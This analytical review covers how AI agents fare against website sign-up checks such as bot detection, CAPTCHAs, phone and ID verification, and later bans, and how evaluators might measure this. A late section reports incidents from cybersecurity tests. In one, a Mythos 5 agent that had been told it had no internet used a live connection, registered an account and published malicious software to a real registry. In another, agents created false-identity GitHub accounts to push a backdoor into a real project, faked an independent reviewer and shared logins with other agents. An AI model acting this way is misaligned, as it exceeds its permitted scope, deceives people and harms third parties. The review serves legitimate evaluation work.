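Companies that sell bot detection have run related experiments that keep the task the same and change the check. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five systems that mostly work in the background, including reCAPTCHA v3, Turnstile and Roundtable's own product, Proof of Human. One of its five tasks was a registration form with name, email and password fields. Each system classified 150 automated sessions. Proof of Human detected the most, about 87%, and the lowest-scoring system detected 33%.

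These averages are less informative about AI agents than the title suggests, because only a third of the sessions used AI agents. Another third used simple scripts, and the rest used browser-automation tools. A system could reach 33% by catching all 50 scripts and nothing else, or 87% by catching every script and every automation tool but only 30 of the 50 AI agents. Only ten of each system's sessions had an AI agent on the registration form.

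In at least one of those, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent filled in the form, and Proof of Human flagged it but Google's reCAPTCHA v3 did not. In *Broken Gates*, reCAPTCHA v3 scored every agent 0.1 in its default browser. The agents, browsers and websites were different, so the two results don't conflict, but either one alone would give a misleading idea of how reCAPTCHA v3 treats AI agents.

One agent can also fare very differently against different systems, as Fayolle and colleagues found on their test websites, and an average detection rate doesn't show this. Suppose one site's system always catches an agent and another's never does. The agent's average detection rate is 50%, but neither site would admit it half the time. It would score zero on a sign-up test at the first site whatever its task skill, so only a test at the second would measure that skill.

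Refusals affected the scores here too. One of the five systems, hCaptcha, shows a puzzle when its checks on a visitor are inconclusive. Roundtable counted such a session as a detected bot unless the agent solved the puzzle, and many agents refused to try, which raised hCaptcha's detection rate. Roundtable acknowledges this and treats hCaptcha's result as an upper bound, adding that most agents could easily solve the puzzles when they tried. That may depend on the difficulty setting, since *Broken Gates* shows several hCaptcha puzzles that none of its agents solved.

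A more serious limitation is that Roundtable did not test how often the systems flag real people. A system that labels every visitor a bot would detect 100% of agents, but no business could use it. Website owners tend to accept some bots to keep customers, so a detection rate reported without a false-positive rate may be higher than the product would achieve in ordinary use.

The company Resemble AI also did not give a sample size or an error rate for humans in its test of bot-detection tools. *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reported that six existing tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of agents disguised as people, while Resemble AI's own product caught at least 98.8%. A website that blocked exactly the visits flagged by one of these six tools would admit between 85% and 97% of the disguised agents.

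Each seller's product won the seller's own test. This can happen without dishonesty, because a company naturally builds its product around the kinds of bot it knows about and then tests it on the same kinds. The results are better evidence that detection varies widely between systems than of how often an agent would get into a given site. In the academic *FP-Agent* experiment, Cloudflare's commercial detection caught one of seven agents, which is broadly in line with Turnstile's position near the bottom of Roundtable's ranking, although the two Cloudflare products are not identical.

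### Puzzles without a platform

Other researchers remove the live service and test only whether a model can solve the puzzle. Song and colleagues did this in *HLL*, their simulated CAPTCHA benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90% on uncluttered pages with puzzles of normal difficulty. Success rates fell when the researchers made the puzzles harder or also required plausible clicks and drags. Not every puzzle family had both versions, so the table compares each result with the same model's average on the same families.

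| Model | Five families, normal | Same five, hard | Eight families, answer only | Same eight, actions checked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |

Checking the actions moved Claude Opus 4.6 from first place to third. Its success rate fell from 98% to 10% on slider puzzles and from 97% to zero on puzzles that require restoring a scrambled picture. The checks required, for example, continuous drags and clicks that were not suspiciously uniform. Some of the drop may come from the software that turns the model's decisions into mouse movements, because a pointer that jumps straight to its destination would fail the drag check even if the model understood the puzzle.

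The hardest family at normal difficulty was clicking icons in a set order, where the eight tested models averaged 21.0% and even Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only 55.5% of the time. Restoring scrambled pictures was the next hardest, at an average of 25.3%. Transcribing text, the classic CAPTCHA, was the easiest, at 84.8%.

In the recorded runs, weak models misread the text or the category they were looking for. Mid-level models often picked the right target but clicked in the wrong place. The strongest models mostly failed when they had to track a sequence or a board that changed after each move.

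Individual figures in this benchmark deserve some caution. GPT-5.4 solved 68.5% of slider puzzles on clean pages and 100% on pages cluttered with distracting content, which ought to be harder. It also did better at restoring pictures when its actions were checked than when they were not. Differences of ten or twenty points between single cells may therefore mean little, but the averages fall by far more than that when actions are checked.

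Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, used saved puzzles instead of an interactive simulator. They showed seven models from 2025 378 puzzles of 18 types and compared the answers with stored solutions. The models reliably solved puzzles that mainly required recognition, such as choosing the pictures that contain a particular animal. They had trouble with clicking objects in order, placing a dot at an exact position, picking out an area, selecting patches of an image and adding up dice. *Broken Gates* reports that first-try success stayed below 20% on six of the puzzle types, even with better instructions and worked examples.

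The two benchmarks agree fairly well about what is difficult. In both, models often recognize the target but fail to give its exact position, or lose count when there are many objects. A website that allows retries is less protected than a first-try success rate below 20% suggests. If it allows three tries and they are independent, an agent that solves 20% of challenges of a certain type will succeed at least once about 49% of the time.

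In a counterpart to the browser experiment, Wang, Zhu and colleagues also kept the models the same but redesigned the animal puzzle to require precise positions and some implicit counting. The success rate of leading models fell from over 95% to 0%.

Models released since these studies can probably solve more of the puzzles, but they may still run out of time. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of Google's reCAPTCHA v2 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 56%. GPT-5 did significantly worse, largely because it reasoned for so long that the challenges expired. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes a much more powerful Claude model that ran out of time on an odd-one-out picture. *HLL* allows up to 20 minutes per puzzle, so it can give full credit for answers that would be too late on a real page.

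### Why a solved puzzle is not an admitted visit

*Broken Gates* argues that offline puzzle sets leave out the steps between a correct answer and access to the site. On a live page, the puzzle software returns a token, a short piece of data that the website sends to the CAPTCHA provider to verify. The provider can consider the browser and the behavior during the attempt, and it can reject an expired token. A model's success rate on saved puzzles is therefore an optimistic estimate of how often it would pass when a live site shows it a puzzle.

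It can also be far too pessimistic, because many visitors never see a puzzle. Where a silent check decides whether to show one, as in the invisible version of reCAPTCHA v2, the share of visits that get through is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c* × *a*

where *s* is the share that the silent check passes immediately, *c* is the share of puzzles the agent solves, and *a* is the share of correct answers that the provider accepts.

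Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent passes the silent check on 90% of its visits and gets a puzzle on the rest. It solves 30% of those puzzles, and the provider accepts all its correct answers, so it gets through 93% of the time. A second agent never passes the silent check. It solves 90% of its puzzles, but the provider accepts only half of its correct answers, so it gets through 45% of the time despite being three times as good at puzzles.

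Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that their results effectively limit what complete agents can do, since no tool can help a model that has misunderstood the picture. That is reasonable for *c*, the puzzle itself, but not for access as a whole, because *s* can be high for an agent that cannot solve any puzzle. For example, reCAPTCHA v3 admitted four agents under the fourth browser condition without requiring them to solve anything.

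## Surveys of what platforms demand: phones, identity documents and bans

An agent that gets past a hidden risk score by switching browsers may still need a phone number or a passport to open an account, and the platform may still ban it weeks later. Most of the evidence about phone checks, identity checks and bans comes from researchers who opened accounts by hand, compared the prices of fake accounts, or recorded how many fake accounts platforms removed.

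### How often people succeed

People often fail to open accounts too. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) inspected 200 of the most popular websites by hand. They created accounts on 142 of the 185 sites that offered them, or about 77%. They visited each site once in Chrome's incognito mode, which starts without cookies, and once through the anonymizing network Tor, so their browsers had about as little history as a newly started agent's.

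An agent that opened accounts on 70% of those sites would fall well short of a perfect score but come close to this human baseline. A site-by-site comparison is more informative. In an invented test on 100 sites, a person opens 77 accounts and an agent opens 50, all on sites where the person also succeeded. Both failed on 23 sites, and the 27 where only the agent failed are the ones to investigate. The agent's success rate on the sites that the person could join is 65%.

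Comparing an agent with a person only works if both use the same network, in the same country, at about the same date. A person at home with a phone and an agent in a data center with no phone face different demands, and the gap between their scores would partly measure that difference. Searles and colleagues warn that their results would probably change if someone repeated the inspection at another time, so their 77% is a poor baseline for an agent tested in 2026.

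Newer figures are harder to interpret. Krause, Suray and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities*, needed accounts to study how websites handle password changes. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they went through the 402 highest-ranked sites on a popularity list and opened accounts on 111 (28%). This share is not a success rate, because the 291 excluded sites include some that charge for an account, some that the researchers could not translate into English, and some that required a contract or a passport. Others banned the new account, for example because it did not belong to a unique or real person. Only the bans and the passport demands are clearly platform checks, and the total does not count them separately.

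Some researchers replace the services that reject them. *How to Drill Into Silos* (2024) describes how to open accounts with companies to collect the personal data they hold, and advises choosing another company if a research profile fails verification. That is sensible for data collection, but a success rate calculated from the final list of companies would be close to 100%.

A human baseline also depends on whether people are willing to finish the task. Searles and colleagues paid people online to solve CAPTCHAs, either as a standalone task or as part of a mock registration form. Between 18% and 45% quit after seeing the first CAPTCHA, depending on the task and the pay, and people given the registration form were more than twice as likely to quit. Evaluators should therefore count people who give up separately from people the platform rejects, just as they should separate an agent's refusals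 from its failures.

### Different demands for different visitors

Services ask new users for very different things. Makowski and Pöhn (2023), in *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, opened accounts at Google, Amazon and Facebook in late 2022 to study how those companies check suspicious logins. *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) compares several social networks, partly through interviews with people who had suffered abuse on them.

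| Service | What a new user had to supply | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tumblr | Email confirmation | *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations* |
| Facebook | Phone number or email address | Makowski and Pöhn |
| WhatsApp | Phone number | *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations* |
| Amazon | Phone number that no other account had used | Makowski and Pöhn |
| Douyin | National ID number and a SIM card registered to it | *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations* |

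TikTok did not require a phone number at sign-up, unlike Douyin, its Chinese version. An agent with only an email account might therefore be able to join TikTok but not Douyin, even though the apps are similar.

The same service can also apply different checks depending on how an account is opened. In Makowski and Pöhn's tests, Google normally required a phone number and accepted each number for two accounts, but it did not ask for one when they opened an account from the settings of an Android phone. When they later logged in from unfamiliar places, Google mostly challenged the accounts that had needed a number at sign-up and left the others alone, even those that had since added one. They had only five Google accounts, and Google may have changed its rules in the four years since, but the result is a good reason to record which device an agent used.

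Google's current help pages could mislead an evaluator who read only one of them. One page, on why Google asks for certain information, describes a phone number as "optional but highly recommended", while another covers the phone verification that Google sometimes requires. Both can be true if Google decides for each visitor whether to require verification. Google also limits how many accounts a phone number can have and how many times it can be used for verification, so repeated test runs could use up a number even if few of them created an account.

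Platforms' demands can depend as much on how many accounts a tester opens as on when the test takes place. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, tests every year or two how well social networks resist fake accounts. In the 2024 round, reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024) met no significant obstacles when registering on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube. A year later, for a new edition of the report, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) followed the same procedure, but Facebook blocked the new accounts and YouTube demanded extra phone verification. The researchers attribute these reactions to having doubled the number of accounts from two to four per platform, though the platforms may also have become stricter. In 2022, Facebook had already blocked further accounts immediately when Makowski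 and Pöhn created them in quick succession.

In the 2025 round, Bluesky let the researchers register by hand without difficulty but immediately suspended accounts they created automatically. Facebook blocked both manual and automated accounts. Without the manual sign-ups as a human baseline, the test would have recorded the same failure on both platforms, although only Bluesky's result suggests that automation was the problem.

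Governments also change what platforms demand. Biometric Update's *Malaysia mandates age checks for social media users, ID verification for advertisers* reports that in June 2026, Malaysia began requiring anyone who opens a social media account to prove their age with the national smart ID card and a live face scan. An agent tested there in May and again in July would face a new obstacle in the second test, and so would a human tester without a Malaysian ID card.

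### What a phone check costs to pass

Phone verifications for fake accounts are bought and sold, and their prices give a rough measure of how much a phone check adds to the cost of an account. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks daily prices in 197 countries for more than 500 platforms. The averages below cover the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

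| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

The price in Japan is about 49 times the price in the United Kingdom. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. A budget of one dollar per account for the phone check would cover the average price in the United States but not in Japan. The same agent would pass in the United States and fail in Japan, so the check would measure the operator's money and location.

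At these prices, it is not very reassuring when an agent in a safety evaluation stops at a phone check. Anthropic's Mythos 5 could not pay for a number, but in many countries an operator who wanted to help such a model could pay for one for less than the price of a cup of coffee.

Paying for a verification does not guarantee an account, though. When the Cambridge researchers tested verifications for US Facebook accounts, 21% of those from one large supplier worked, compared with more than 90% from another, largely because platforms can recognize some kinds of phone number. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) quotes WhatsApp as saying it also screens users with "technical and behavioral signals". An agent with a phone number can therefore still fail on its risk score.

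A high price is also weak evidence that a platform is strict, because demand affects prices too. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the index, suggested to The Star that accounts on messaging apps may cost more because the apps vet users more carefully. But in the 30 days before national elections, the average price rose by 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, probably because people running influence campaigns wanted local numbers.

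The cost per account also depends on how many accounts can share a number. *Identity Amortization* (2026) models this with prices from an older study of fake Google accounts. A single-use verification cost 14 cents, and everything else the account needed cost about half a cent, for a total of 14.6 cents. A SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents but could serve several accounts. The paper assumes five accounts per card, which lowers the total to between 3.4 and 9 cents per account. A platform that accepts each number only once removes this saving. The prices are out of date, but the calculation still shows why limiting accounts per number can matter more than the phone check itself.

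A proposed US rule could turn phone checks into identity checks. On 30 April 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission adopted a proposal that would make phone companies collect a customer's name, physical address and government ID number before activating service, according to BGR's *Burner Phones Are Legal In The US, But A New FCC Crackdown*. Mondaq's *Robocall Enforcement Continues Shift Upstream* explains that the proposal targets illegal calls, not fake accounts. If it becomes a rule, an American phone number would be evidence that somebody once showed identification, and prices may move closer to those in Japan. An agent without a phone would then have a harder time getting one, even though the sign-up page would look the same.

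### What it means to pass an identity check

An AI agent has no legal identity, so it can pass identity verification only with a person's documents or with false ones. Current checks are also hard to pass without a person taking part. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks some users for an original, physical photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and does not accept scans, screenshots or digital IDs. An agent could open the right page and explain the instructions, but a person would have to present the ID and take any selfie required.

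According to GoCardless' *Special Notice for Merchants Operating in the US*, federal law requires financial institutions to obtain, verify and record information that identifies each person who opens an account. When an agent fills in a bank's form with its user's details, the bank identifies the user, who owns the account.

Evaluators therefore have to decide in advance what counts as a pass and distinguish at least three outcomes. If the operator consents and completes the check with their own documents, the run is a success at assisted registration, but the agent has not acquired an account independently. If the agent stops at the demand and reports it accurately, it has completed every step open to it, and the evaluator can record "stopped at identity verification" with the share of steps completed. If the agent uses forged documents, or another person's without permission, it has committed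 fraud. Safety evaluators may need to know whether an agent would or could do this, but they should test it in a simulation, as RepliBench did with its made-up identity card, and report the result separately from ordinary sign-up success.

Adding the three outcomes together would produce a meaningless number. An agent that forged an identity card might score 1, one that stopped and asked for help might score 0, and one whose operator held up a passport might score 1, although the second behaved best and the third may have been no more capable than the second.

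An identity check does not measure skill, even among people. BGR cites an estimate that 2.6 million Americans have no government-issued photo ID, and they would fail such a check just as an agent would.

Krause and colleagues left out services that demand a passport. This works well in a study of form-filling but less well in a study of autonomy, because the services that demand documents include banks and other companies that handle money. An evaluator who excludes them should say so, or readers may assume that an agent with a high score could also open a bank account.

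### Bans as a delayed verdict

Platforms can close an account after approving it, so the result of a sign-up test depends on when the evaluator checks. In the following invented example, two agents each make 20 sign-up attempts, and the evaluator logs in to every account again after one day and after 30 days.

| Survival window | First agent: accounts that work | Success rate | Second agent: accounts that work | Success rate |
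|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100% | 12 | 60% |
| 1 day | 14 | 70% | 12 | 60% |
| 30 days | 5 | 25% | 10 | 50% |

The first agent's success rate can correctly be reported as 100%, 70% or 25%, depending on the measure. It is ahead of the second agent on the first two measures and behind on the third. A paper that reported only "20 of 20 accounts opened" would omit the platform's later decision on 15 of them.

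Checking twice also shows when the losses happened. The first agent lost 30% of its accounts on the first day and then an average of about 3.5% of the remaining accounts per day. That pattern would suggest that an automatic review soon after sign-up caught many of the lost accounts and something slower caught the rest. A 30-day check alone could not have distinguished this pattern from a steady decline.

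The right window depends on what the account is for. An agent that uses a mailbox to receive one confirmation code needs it for a few minutes. A system that rents computing power to keep itself running needs its cloud account for as long as it runs, so a test of replication should use a window of weeks at least.

How an account is used after signup also affects whether it survives, so evaluators should keep later use the same for every agent. Makowski and Pöhn's Facebook accounts worked until the researchers logged in through connections that appeared to be abroad. Facebook then blocked two of the accounts. Uploading a photo of the user lifted the suspension, but further logins brought it back. An evaluator who checks on accounts from a different network could likewise cause the bans that the test is meant to measure.

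SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to ask a small subset of users with flagged accounts for identification, as an alternative to suspending them outright. A person could show a passport and continue, while an agent would lose the account unless its operator stepped in. Besides "active" and "banned", evaluators need a separate category for accounts that are locked until someone proves their identity.

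The best independent data on account survival come from the NATO centre's experiments. The researchers bought fake likes, comments and other engagement for their own test posts, identified the accounts that delivered it, and later checked how many still existed. The 2025 round covered 30,011 accounts.

| Platform | Removed within four weeks, 2024 | Removed within five weeks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 2% | 96% |
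| X | 50% | 82% |
| YouTube | 2% | 55% |
| Bluesky | Not tested | 55% |
| Facebook | 25% | 39% |
| Instagram | 10% | 22% |
| TikTok | 3% | 4% |

The average across platforms rose from about 15% to 50.4%. One extra week cannot explain the change at VKontakte, a Russian social network. If VKontakte treated an agent's accounts like these, their survival rate would have fallen from 98% to 4% in a year without any change in the agent.

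That assumption is doubtful, because the experiment did not follow accounts from the day of their creation, and their ages are unknown. Accounts that a platform had removed in the first hours were no longer there to deliver likes, so the sample overrepresents accounts that had already survived for a while. On the other hand, all the sampled accounts had taken part in paid manipulation, which gives a platform more reason to act than an agent's single quiet account would.

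The researchers' own accounts are closer to a sign-up test, though there were only four per platform. Two months after the experiment began, Bluesky removed all four and X removed two, both citing inauthentic behavior. A test that ended after 30 days would probably have counted all six as successes.

Survival rates also affect the effective price of a fake account. In the 2025 round, a ready-made account cost an average of 1.3 euro cents on X and 7.2 on TikTok. But if 18% of X accounts and 96% of TikTok accounts last five weeks, each account that lasts that long costs a little over 7 cents on either platform. This comparison is rough because the prices and survival rates come from different accounts, but it suggests that a platform that looks lenient at sign-up may compensate by removing more fake accounts later.

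### What platforms' own counts leave out

The platforms have much better data than any outside researcher, but they publish little of what an evaluator needs. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that the company blocks millions of attempts to create fake Facebook accounts every day and detects millions more, "often within minutes after creation". This is the closest the platforms' reports come to giving a survival time, but it could describe a platform that catches 90% of fakes within minutes or one that catches 40% that fast and takes months to catch the others.

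Meta (2026) reports that it acted against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, but these counts exclude blocked sign-up attempts. Without the number of attempts, nobody outside the company can calculate an admission rate. The rise might mean that more people tried to create fake accounts, that detection improved, or that the sign-up checks let more of them through. Stricter sign-up checks could make the published number fall.

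TikTok's figures vary just as widely. Dhaka Tribune reports that the platform removed 147.7 million fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and Nepali Times' *TikTok Q1 report* gives 86 million for the first quarter of 2026, a drop of about 42%. The drop doesn't show whether an agent tested in both quarters would have faced tighter, looser or unchanged checks.

Meta's *Scam Protection Center* adds that the company found 99.9% of the fake accounts it removed in late 2025 before anyone reported them. A fake account that operates for two years without a complaint before Meta finds it counts toward the 99.9% just as one removed after two minutes does, so the figure doesn't measure speed. It also excludes fakes that Meta never finds. Meta estimates that fakes made up about 5% of Facebook's daily users in that quarter, so many evidently survive.

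A count by stage would be more useful, and LinkedIn has published one. In six months of 2021, it stopped 11.9 million fake accounts at registration and restricted another 4.4 million before members reported them, according to Make Tech Easier. Of the fakes caught at these two stages, 73% were stopped at registration. If the same proportion held for an agent's rejected sign-ups, a test with no survival window would miss about a quarter of the rejections. The figures leave out undetected fakes and the age of each account at removal.

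Platforms that report their enforcement in more detail do not necessarily remove more fake accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues rated TikTok the most transparent of the seven platforms, yet it removed the smallest share of the fake accounts they tracked. TikTok cleared fake engagement from a sample of posts they pointed out, but left similar activity on posts they had not mentioned. X removed 82% of its fake accounts but published no enforcement update during the period.

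Platforms also ban real people. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average enforcement precision of around 91% on Facebook in the first half of the year, which implies that roughly one action in eleven was a mistake. The figure covers enforcement in general, and the error rate for new accounts may differ. If a tenth of the accounts that people open honestly disappear within a month, an agent's 30-day survival rate of 85% is close to normal. To measure the rate for honest accounts, evaluators would have to open some by hand alongside the agent's and check both sets on the same days.

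## Accounts that agents opened or tried to open outside any sign-up test

Agents sometimes open accounts without being asked because they need one to finish another task. In 2026, Anthropic and AISI each reported a case from a hacking exercise. The agents faced real platforms with active checks, and they had many hours and could use any service they chose. Few deliberate sign-up tests are this realistic, but nobody designed these exercises to measure registration.

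### The software-registry incident

In the Anthropic run, in April 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model's plan was to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, for the fictional company to install.

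To publish on PyPI, the model needed an account, which required an email address, and the email providers it tried required a phone number. It looked for a free number, then tried several ways to get money to buy one, but every attempt failed. It eventually registered another way and published the package, which 15 outside systems installed.

The obstacles described in Infobae's *Anthropic revela el punto débil de sus agentes de IA rebeldes* (2026) belong to different factors in a sign-up score.

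| Obstacle | What happened | What it mainly tested |
|---|---|---|
| Picture puzzles at the registry | The model went over the same images again and again, and at least one challenge expired | Task skill, including speed |
| A puzzle that opened in a new window | The model had trouble noticing the window | Task skill |
| Email confirmation | The model had no mailbox | Possession |
| Phone number for the mailbox | The model never obtained one | Possession and money |
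| A slider puzzle on the way to a phone number | The model failed it | Task skill |

A pass-or-fail score would record this run as a success and hide that the model never solved the slider or got a phone number.

The published transcript is 1,022 pages long, as Capelouto (2026) noted in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, and press reports disagree on how much of it deals with CAPTCHAs. Inc. Russia puts it at about 150 pages, or 15%. Infobae writes of hundreds of pages and quotes a data scientist who guessed 95%. That guess is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's timeline, in which about a quarter of the model's 1,881 actions came after it had published the package. During that period it was mostly collecting stolen logins and preparing a second package. The 150-page figure is more plausible, though it may cover only the puzzles and not the search for a mailbox and a phone.

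Neither count measures only how hard the checks were. According to Infobae, the model detected late in the process that it had been repeating challenges it no longer needed to pass. Some of those pages therefore resulted from the agent losing track of its progress.

The model started trying email providers at about action 85, searched for a phone number from about action 300 to 560, and published the package at about action 1,395. A sign-up test that allowed 200 actions from the first email attempt would have ended while the model was still trying email providers, and one that allowed 400 would have ended during that search for a phone number. Both would have recorded a failure for an agent that later succeeded. An evaluator therefore has to report the limit on actions or time along with the score, because an agent that fails within the limit may succeed if given longer.

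PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. A test with a 30-day survival window would count that as a quick failure for the agent, even though the account had already served its purpose.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). The model had been told it was offline, so it arguably had reasonable grounds for treating everything it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that view in September, after a longer investigation. It now attributes the model's conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

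In one experiment behind the change, the researchers showed the results of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment about 1% of the time.

When the model encountered the bot protection on PyPI's registration page, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it acknowledged that uploading the package to the real registry would be wrong, but then convinced itself again that the internet was simulated.

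The researchers also replayed the run to that point and asked the model how likely it was that the target was real, and it gave an estimate of 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 2% or less and gave as its reason that registering a throwaway account was not the harmful step. It also wrote that it would stop if it met a genuine-looking identity check. The reported obstacles don't show whether it would have, since they included phone checks but no demand for a document.

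The new explanation doesn't change the facts of the registration, but it changes what they imply about the model's propensity to act this way. If the model had simply been misled about where it was, correct information should have stopped it. In the replays, evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to say so but did not clearly change its actions. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live stopped uploads by the original route.

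A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after it. An evaluator measuring willingness to register could therefore get very different rates depending on where the reminder appears.

### Accounts under false identities

AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on simulated company networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

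In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent created email addresses and GitHub accounts, then used one account to submit the code and another to pose as an independent user who had reviewed it. The project's maintainer rejected the code after a member of the public warned that it was malicious.

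According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent failed a CAPTCHA on GitHub's sign-up page and later registered without being given any challenge. Its ability to solve puzzles presumably did not change in between. A score based only on the final result would credit the agent with passing GitHub's defenses, even though it failed the only puzzle it is known to have faced.

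GPT-5.6 Sol's run is better evidence of skill. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it registered with six internet infrastructure providers and got past four CAPTCHAs, so at least two of the six let it in without a CAPTCHA. The report does not mention how many other providers, if any, turned it away, so its success rate is unknown.

In AISI's report, Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). These rates cover all unsanctioned actions, of which opening an account was only one kind. According to The Hacker News, it has not been established that the two models ran under matching conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, which gave it more reason to look for help outside the test.

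The runs were not independent either. One agent published its GitHub login so that other agents on the same challenge could use it, and left instructions for working together. Later agents found and used what it had left. In a sign-up test, an agent that finds a working login can end the run with an account it did not register. Evaluators who run many copies of an agent at once should check which run created each account and when, and should search for anything earlier runs left behind before starting a new batch.

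It is unknown how long the accounts would have lasted, because AISI, the evaluator, told GitHub about the activity and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind.

### A log from an agent-run business

Milder cases come from people who let agents run a project in public and publish what happens. Field Notes Studio's *The Signup Wall* is a post by a business that describes itself as run entirely by AI agents. They needed accounts for ordinary purposes, such as hosting a blog, and the post lists where they got stuck:

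- GitHub and GitLab, another code host, showed a puzzle about rotated images that the agents' tools could not solve.
- Codeberg, a smaller code host, rejected their email address because it came from a provider on a blocklist.
- Neocities, a web host, required them to drag a puzzle piece into place.
- The CAPTCHA at mail.com never finished loading.
- Several services also wanted a code sent by text message.

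The studio concludes that sign-up forms are the real limit on what its agents can do alone, since the agents write, review and publish without help. The post is weak evidence for this because AI agents wrote it about themselves, and it does not include the model's name, the number of attempts, or any screenshots or logs. It is hosted on Codeberg, whose registration form had rejected the studio, so somebody eventually obtained an account there, but the post omits who did and how.

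The studio's working rule would produce failures in any case, because its agents try an obstacle only a couple of times before passing it to a person. The rule is sensible for a business, since repeated attempts cost money and a person can clear most of these checks in about two minutes. Mythos 5 kept going for more than a thousand actions. Even if both agents were equally skilled, this difference in persistence could explain why Mythos 5 opened an account and the studio's agent waited for a human.

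Still, the list of obstacles is believable because it resembles the one from the registry incident. Both include picture puzzles, a puzzle that requires dragging, email addresses and phone numbers. Because the two sources are so different, their agreement is some evidence of where agents get stuck, though neither shows how often this happens.

### How the cases came to be published

Suppose 100 agents with open internet access try to open an account, 10 succeed, and two of those 10 use their accounts to do damage. An investigation that looks for damage will find only those two. A reader who knows only the published cases will see two successes in two attempts, although the true success rate is 10%.

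The registry incident became public in much this way. If Mythos 5 had given up at the CAPTCHA, it would not have published the package, and there would have been little to disclose. Anthropic later extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring about harm, but Anthropic was not looking for agents that opened an account and did nothing serious with it, or for agents that tried to open one and failed.

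The number of transcripts is not a useful denominator, because most of them presumably came from agents that had no reason to open an account, and many of those agents could not reach a sign-up page.

The studio's post has the opposite bias because it covers obstacles and leaves out services that let the agents in without trouble. It mentions that the agents got past some obstacles but doesn't name the services involved. Combining the post with the incident reports would not cancel the two biases, because nobody knows the size of either.

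Even if the registry run had been a random trial, one success in one attempt would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5%. These incidents do show that agents can open accounts on live services without a person's help, since a single documented success is enough to establish that it is possible.

The models also ran without some of the safeguards that their developers attach to released products. Anthropic tested those safeguards and found that the filters against hacking on several of its released models would have blocked the run almost at once, because the instructions for the exercise trigger them. A separate filter in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, checks individual actions and would have denied 66% of those in the registry run.

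These results show that the public versions would have been much less likely to carry out the attack. They are less informative about ordinary registration, because a request to open an email account doesn't mention hacking and so may not trigger a filter that reacts to hacking.

### Comparison with earlier tests

Many agents in METR's 2023 pilot could not register with an email provider, and all seven models in RepliBench failed its simulated identity check. The 2026 incidents are mostly consistent with these earlier results, even though they appear to contradict them.

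No agent in either incident is reported to have passed an identity check with a real or forged document, and Mythos 5 never got a phone number. The incidents are consistent with the older tests on checks that require an identity document or a phone number.

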